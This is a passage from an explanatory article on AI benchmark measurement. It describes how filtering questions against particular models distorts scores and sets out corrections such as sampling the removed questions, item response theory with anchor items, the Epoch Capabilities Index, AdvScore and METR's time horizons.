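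The sample doesn't have to be large. The estimate has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points with 889 saved questions and about 1.7 points with only 200. The sample would also reveal damage that the filtered test misses. If the first successor got only half of the easy questions right, it would solve about 526 of the 889 saved questions instead of 820.

If nobody tests the removed questions, no weighting of the remaining ones can substitute for them. The successor might get none of the 8,890 removed questions right or all of them, so its score on the pool could be anywhere from 2.4% to 91.3%.

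The questions in Humanity's Last Exam aren't enough for this correction, because both the public and private sets contain only questions that passed the filter. The organizers would also need the drafts it rejected. They would have to merge different versions of the same question and ask reviewers to discard drafts that were too poor to use, whether or not a model had answered them.

Adversarial collection doesn't produce a finished pool of unfiltered questions to sample. A builder could instead ask each writer for one question before showing them any model's answers, and use these first drafts as the unfiltered sample. Designers who target known weaknesses may have no removed questions to sample either. To estimate performance on grid puzzles in general, for example, the ARC-AGI-2 team would have to add some of the simpler kinds of puzzle they had moved away from.

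Sampling recovers the score on the pool but doesn't correct the pool's faults. If the organizers asked only for very hard questions, the corrected score still applies only to very hard questions. Any wrong answer keys in the pool also still affect the score.

### Setting the filter models aside

When a benchmark has no such sample, readers can still avoid the most unfair comparisons by removing the filter models, and any model built on the same pretrained base, from the ranking. Phang and colleagues found that filtering usually pushes these models down several places.

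The builder should also run the filter models again on the finished test and use their new scores as the starting point. On the invented four-failure test, the filter model scores about 10% on a new run, so the first successor's 21.8% is a gain of about 12 points rather than 22. The new runs should use the same settings as the later models' runs, including any limit on reasoning, so that the settings don't account for part of the difference.

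A new run won't help with a model that nearly always repeats its answers, because it will score close to zero again.

Setting models aside doesn't restore the missing questions either, and the remaining models may have trouble with the same questions as the filter model. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, report an average correlation of about 0.73 between different models in which tasks they could complete. If models overlap that much on a filtered test, a model from an unrelated company will fail many of the questions that the filter model failed. Models closely related to the filter model can also be hard to identify, because a company may not reveal which base model it started from.

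### Comparing a score with a prediction

Another approach is to compare a model's score on the hard test with the score we would expect from its general ability. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two image classifiers. One scores 80% on an ordinary test and 75% on a harder one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second classifier scores slightly higher on the harder test, but its score drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

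To put a number on this, the team used the line that they had fitted to the scores of ordinary classifiers. It gives a predicted score on the harder test for any score on the ordinary one. Then:

effective robustness = actual score on the harder test − predicted score

If the line predicts 70% for the first classifier and 81% for the second, their effective robustness is +5 and −5 points.

A test filtered to keep the questions one model fails needs separate trend lines for models below and above that model's accuracy. ImageNet-A was filtered with ResNet-50, and when scores on it are plotted against standard ImageNet accuracy, the trend bends sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted the classifiers on each side of the bend separately. A single line would be too high near the bend and too low at the top, making models close to ResNet-50 look unusually fragile and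 the best models look unusually robust.

Suppose a filter model scores 90% on an ordinary test and 2% on the filtered one. Suppose also that each further point on the ordinary test goes with 8 more points on the filtered test. A later model that scores 93% on the ordinary test should then score about 26% on the filtered one. If it does, the large rise on the filtered test is only what three points of ordinary progress would produce. A score of 40% would suggest that the developer had fixed something specific. A score of 10% would be evidence of a separate weakness, because the model would be well behind others of similar general ability.

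High effective robustness doesn't always mean that a model is more useful. Taori and colleagues used a set of nearly identical video frames to test classifiers trained to resist deliberately altered images. On average, these classifiers scored 6.7 points higher than predicted from their ordinary test scores. But the versions based on ResNet-50 scored 8.5 points lower than an ordinary ResNet-50 on the same frames. The training had lowered their ordinary test scores so much that the predicted score fell further than the actual one. The team therefore recommends checking both the gap between the actual and predicted scores and the change in the actual score.

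The method is also of little use for models weaker than the filter model, because they all score close to guessing. And it requires an unfiltered test that measures the same skill and still has a spread of scores. Humanity's Last Exam has no obvious counterpart like this. The older academic tests are nearly saturated, and a prediction based on the difference between 92% and 93% would be very uncertain.

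### Item response theory and anchor items

To compare models that took different tests, researchers need a common scale. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. A widely used version gives the probability P that a test-taker answers a question correctly as:

P = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

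- θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability.
- b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.
- c is the chance of getting the question right by guessing.

For a multiple-choice question with four options, c is 0.25. If a is 1 and a model's ability equals the question's difficulty, the model has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, halfway between guessing and certainty. A model two units more able has a 91% chance, and one two units less able has a 34% chance.

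Researchers estimate these values from a table of right and wrong answers. A computer adjusts the abilities and difficulties until the predicted probabilities fit the table as well as possible. Only the differences between ability and difficulty affect the fit, so adding 5 to every ability and difficulty wouldn't change it. Researchers have to choose a zero point and a unit.

Anchor items are questions given to both older and newer models so that scores on an old test and its replacement can be compared. Suppose last year's models scored 70% on the old test and this year's models score 20% on the new one. Either the models got worse or the new test is harder, and we can't tell which from these two scores. Now suppose both generations also answer the same 20 anchor items, and last year's models get 50% right while this year's get 80%. This suggests that the models improved and the new test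 is harder.

This year's models therefore have odds of 4 to 1 on the anchors, compared with even odds for last year's. If a is 1 for every question and guessing plays no part, the same factor of four applies to any other question. This year's models have odds of 1 to 4 on the new test, so last year's would have had odds of about 1 to 16, or a score of about 6%. This calculation treats the questions within each set as equally hard. On the new test, the models improved from an estimated 6% to 20%, even though the best score appeared to fall from 70% to 20%.

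The result depends on the anchors being equally fair to both generations. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used ten whole benchmarks as anchors to study how fast AI services of a given capability are getting cheaper. Each anchor needed at least ten scores from before July 2024 and ten from after, and the later models' scores still had to vary. In an audit of nine of the anchors, six behaved differently for older and newer models, as one might expect if newer models had trained on the questions.

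When Zhu dropped those six anchors, the order of the models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But under two of three ways of handling measurement error, the part of the price decline that came from rising capability shrank by about half. Leaked anchors could therefore leave a ranking intact while making progress look much faster than it was. Rerunning the analysis without the suspect anchors would show whether an estimate of improvement depends on them.

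### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It combines 41 benchmarks, and few models have been tested on all of them. But if some models have been tested on benchmarks A and B, and others on B and C, the shared benchmark B makes it possible to put A and C on the same scale, even if no model has been tested on both.

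The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which fitted a formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. It used each model's average score on a benchmark because results for single questions often weren't available. The formula gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, but it has no term for guessing.

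Epoch AI fixes the scale of its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should rise from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has the same estimated difficulty but whose scores rise more gradually with capability. Both improvements count as ten points on the index, so it can correct for the steep climb that often follows a low launch score, once enough models have been tested on the new benchmark.

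The best models have been gaining about 14 to 15 points a year on this scale, roughly three quarters of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, gives about 15 points a year since April 2024, and a September 2026 analysis gives 14 points a year since September 2024. Ho and colleagues found a rise of 0.55 units a year on their own scale, or about 13 to 16 ECI points, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used for the conversion. The index kept rising through the launches of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, while the best scores on each new test were close to zero.

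The scale is least reliable for new benchmarks that almost every model fails, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated how difficult these are. With a slope of 1, a model four units below a benchmark's difficulty should score 1.8%, and one five units below should score 0.7%. On a test of 100 questions, that is a difference of about one right answer. Researchers can tell from such scores that a benchmark is very hard for current models, but they can't tell how hard until models score higher.

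### Two ways a common scale can mislead

Reusing the answers that decided which questions to keep can bias the difficulty estimates. The invented four-failure test contains 188 questions that the filter model gets right half of the time. In the filter's records, the model failed each of them four times out of four, as it did the hard questions. An analysis based on those records would overestimate the difficulty of the 188 questions, underestimate the filter model's ability, or both. The records have the opposite bias for the removed questions, because the filter model solved each of them at least once.

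Scoring new answers, preferably from several models that weren't used to filter the questions, avoids this bias. Collecting several answers from each model to each question is better still. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 20, enough to distinguish a model that usually succeeds from one that got lucky.

Their results also show that the choice of models matters a lot. They looked for questions on which weaker models did suspiciously better than stronger ones. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they flagged about 4% of the questions with six models from one family, but 28% with a mixed group. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, 62% of the questions showed no overall rise in accuracy from the weakest to the strongest of six Qwen3 models. For such a question, the answers can't be used to place its difficulty on the scale. A strictly filtered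 test will have many questions like this at launch, because nearly every model fails them.

A single scale can also hide a real weakness. Suppose two models both score 150 on the index, but one of them can't read diagrams and makes up for it by being unusually good at programming. Judged by the index alone, they would seem equally capable.

Ho and colleagues found signs of such differences. Their single number predicted an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies had concentrated on different skills.

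Researchers can look for a separate weakness by subtracting the predicted score from the actual score on each benchmark, much as Taori and colleagues did with photographs. If models score lower than predicted on several independent tests of the same skill, they probably have a specific problem with that skill. A shortfall on only one filtered test could be due to the filter.

### Checking whether a test is still harder for models than for people

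A test that once fooled models while people found it easy may stop doing so, even if researchers go on citing the old results. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, developed a measure called AdvScore to detect this. They collect answers from people and models and use item response theory to put both on one scale. For each question, they calculate the chance that a skilled person answers correctly and subtract the chance for a skilled model, where "skilled" means above the average of one's own group. They then adjust this margin:

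AdvScore = margin ÷ (1 + disagreement) × (1 + discrimination)

Disagreement measures how much the most skilled people differ in their chances of answering correctly, and a high value may mean the question is ambiguous. Discrimination runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to questions that separate strong test-takers from weak ones. If a skilled person has an 80% chance of answering correctly and a skilled model 50%, with disagreement of 0.1 and discrimination of 0.9, the question's AdvScore is 0.52. A dataset's score is the average over its questions, and a negative score means models now do better than people.

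Sung and colleagues compared four datasets using ten language models:

| Dataset | Type of question | Average margin | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | General knowledge | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | General knowledge | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | Fact-checking | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | Two-step general knowledge | −0.12 | −0.21 |

TrickMe had the highest score with the models of 2020, but its score then fell sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. The questions in these datasets stayed the same, so the changes came from the models. By 2024, Bamboogle's questions were easier for models than for people, so a researcher who cited them that year as an example of the opposite would have been wrong.

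AdvQA's first place is less impressive than it looks, because the team that created AdvScore also built AdvQA and used the score to reward its question writers. The penalty for ambiguity is also mild, since even the greatest possible disagreement would lower a question's score by only a third. A badly worded question can therefore still get a high score. AdvScore also requires human answers, so calculating it for Humanity's Last Exam would require first giving the questions to people who hadn't seen the answers.

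### Using the questions that models already solve

Questions that a filter removes can still help compare models, because two models can reach the same right answer in different ways. One might find a bug in a program immediately, while another tries six wrong fixes first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a way to use these differences.

The researchers, from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations, grouped models by half-year of release. They called a question saturated if the three best models from the previous half-year had all solved it. For each new model, they used only the transcripts, or full records of its work, from saturated questions it had answered correctly. In the most successful version, a language model compared two transcripts at a time and judged which showed more ability. The researchers used these judgments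 to predict how well each new model would do on the harder questions.

They tested this on 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, maths, coding and cybersecurity. The predictions had an average squared error of 0.26. The error was about 5.3 times larger for a baseline that used only scores, and it was 1.01 when a language model graded one transcript at a time instead of comparing two.

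The baseline was weak, though. All the models had perfect scores on the questions used, so every new model was assigned the average ability of the previous half-year's models. This assumed no progress in a period when models were improving quickly. A baseline that extended the recent trend would have been harder to beat.

The method also failed in some earlier periods. In maths and science, it did no better than the baseline in four of ten tests. It underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, when an accurate reading would have been most useful. It also depends on access to a model's reasoning, which many companies don't publish. Hiding the reasoning raised the error in coding from 0.18 to 0.62. For now, the method looks more like a way to supplement new tests than to replace them, but it gives builders another reason to keep the questions that models get right.

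### Choosing tasks without looking at failures

Benchmark builders can avoid much of this correction by choosing tasks without regard to what models get wrong, as Kwa and colleagues did at METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems. They argue that many benchmarks, such as HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, consist of tasks chosen because models struggle with them compared with people, which biases the comparison with human performance.

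METR's alternative measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. If a model succeeds on half the tasks that take a programmer an hour, its time horizon is one hour. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

The formula for the time horizon is similar to that of item response theory, but a task's difficulty is based on how long humans take to do it, not on the models' results. A task therefore can't look harder because a filter model failed it by chance, and testing a new model doesn't change the ratings of earlier models.

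The 170 tasks came from three sources. METR staff wrote 71 very short tasks, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, without running any model on them, then dropped five that more than one person had failed. Another 97 tasks, lasting from a minute to 30 hours, came from HCAST, a collection whose builders aimed for realistic work and didn't try to make the tasks as hard as possible. The last seven are research problems in machine learning that take about eight hours each. Kwa and colleagues describe only the very short tasks as written without knowledge of model performance, so there is less evidence that the longer ones were selected neutrally.

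Tasks chosen this way can still be unrepresentative. A computer had to be able to score each one, which rules out a lot of ordinary work. Most HCAST tasks involve only text because models are relatively good at text, and that choice favours the models. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, although performance on these rose at a similar rate.

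Human working time also depends on who does the work. In a small experiment with METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same problems. A model's time horizon could therefore be an hour when measured against contractors but only a few minutes when measured against maintainers. Even without the filter, a benchmark can saturate. Once models can complete nearly all the tasks, METR has to find longer ones, and choosing them based on what models still fail could introduce a new bias.

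### What a benchmark paper should report

Readers can make few of these corrections themselves unless the builders publish how they made the test. A paper on a filtered benchmark should give at least these details:

- *Pool size.* This means the number of distinct questions before any filtering. A count of attempts, like the one for Humanity's Last Exam, isn't enough.
- *Filter models.* Readers need the exact versions and settings to know which models to leave out of a comparison. The base model matters too, if the builders know it.
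- *Number of runs.* A question that a model failed once is different from one that it failed ten times. The paper should also give each filter model's score on a new run of the finished test.
- *Share removed.* Builders should count the questions removed by the filter separately from those that human reviewers rejected. They should also save a random sample of the filtered-out questions for testing later models.
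- *Error rate.* Experts should check a random sample of the final questions, so that readers can estimate the highest score a perfect model could get.
- *Human results on unselected items.* People should try a random sample of the original pool under the same rules as the models, including the number of attempts.

The ARC-AGI-2 paper nearly meets the last requirement, because Chollet and colleagues report human results for all the candidate puzzles as well as for the ones they kept.
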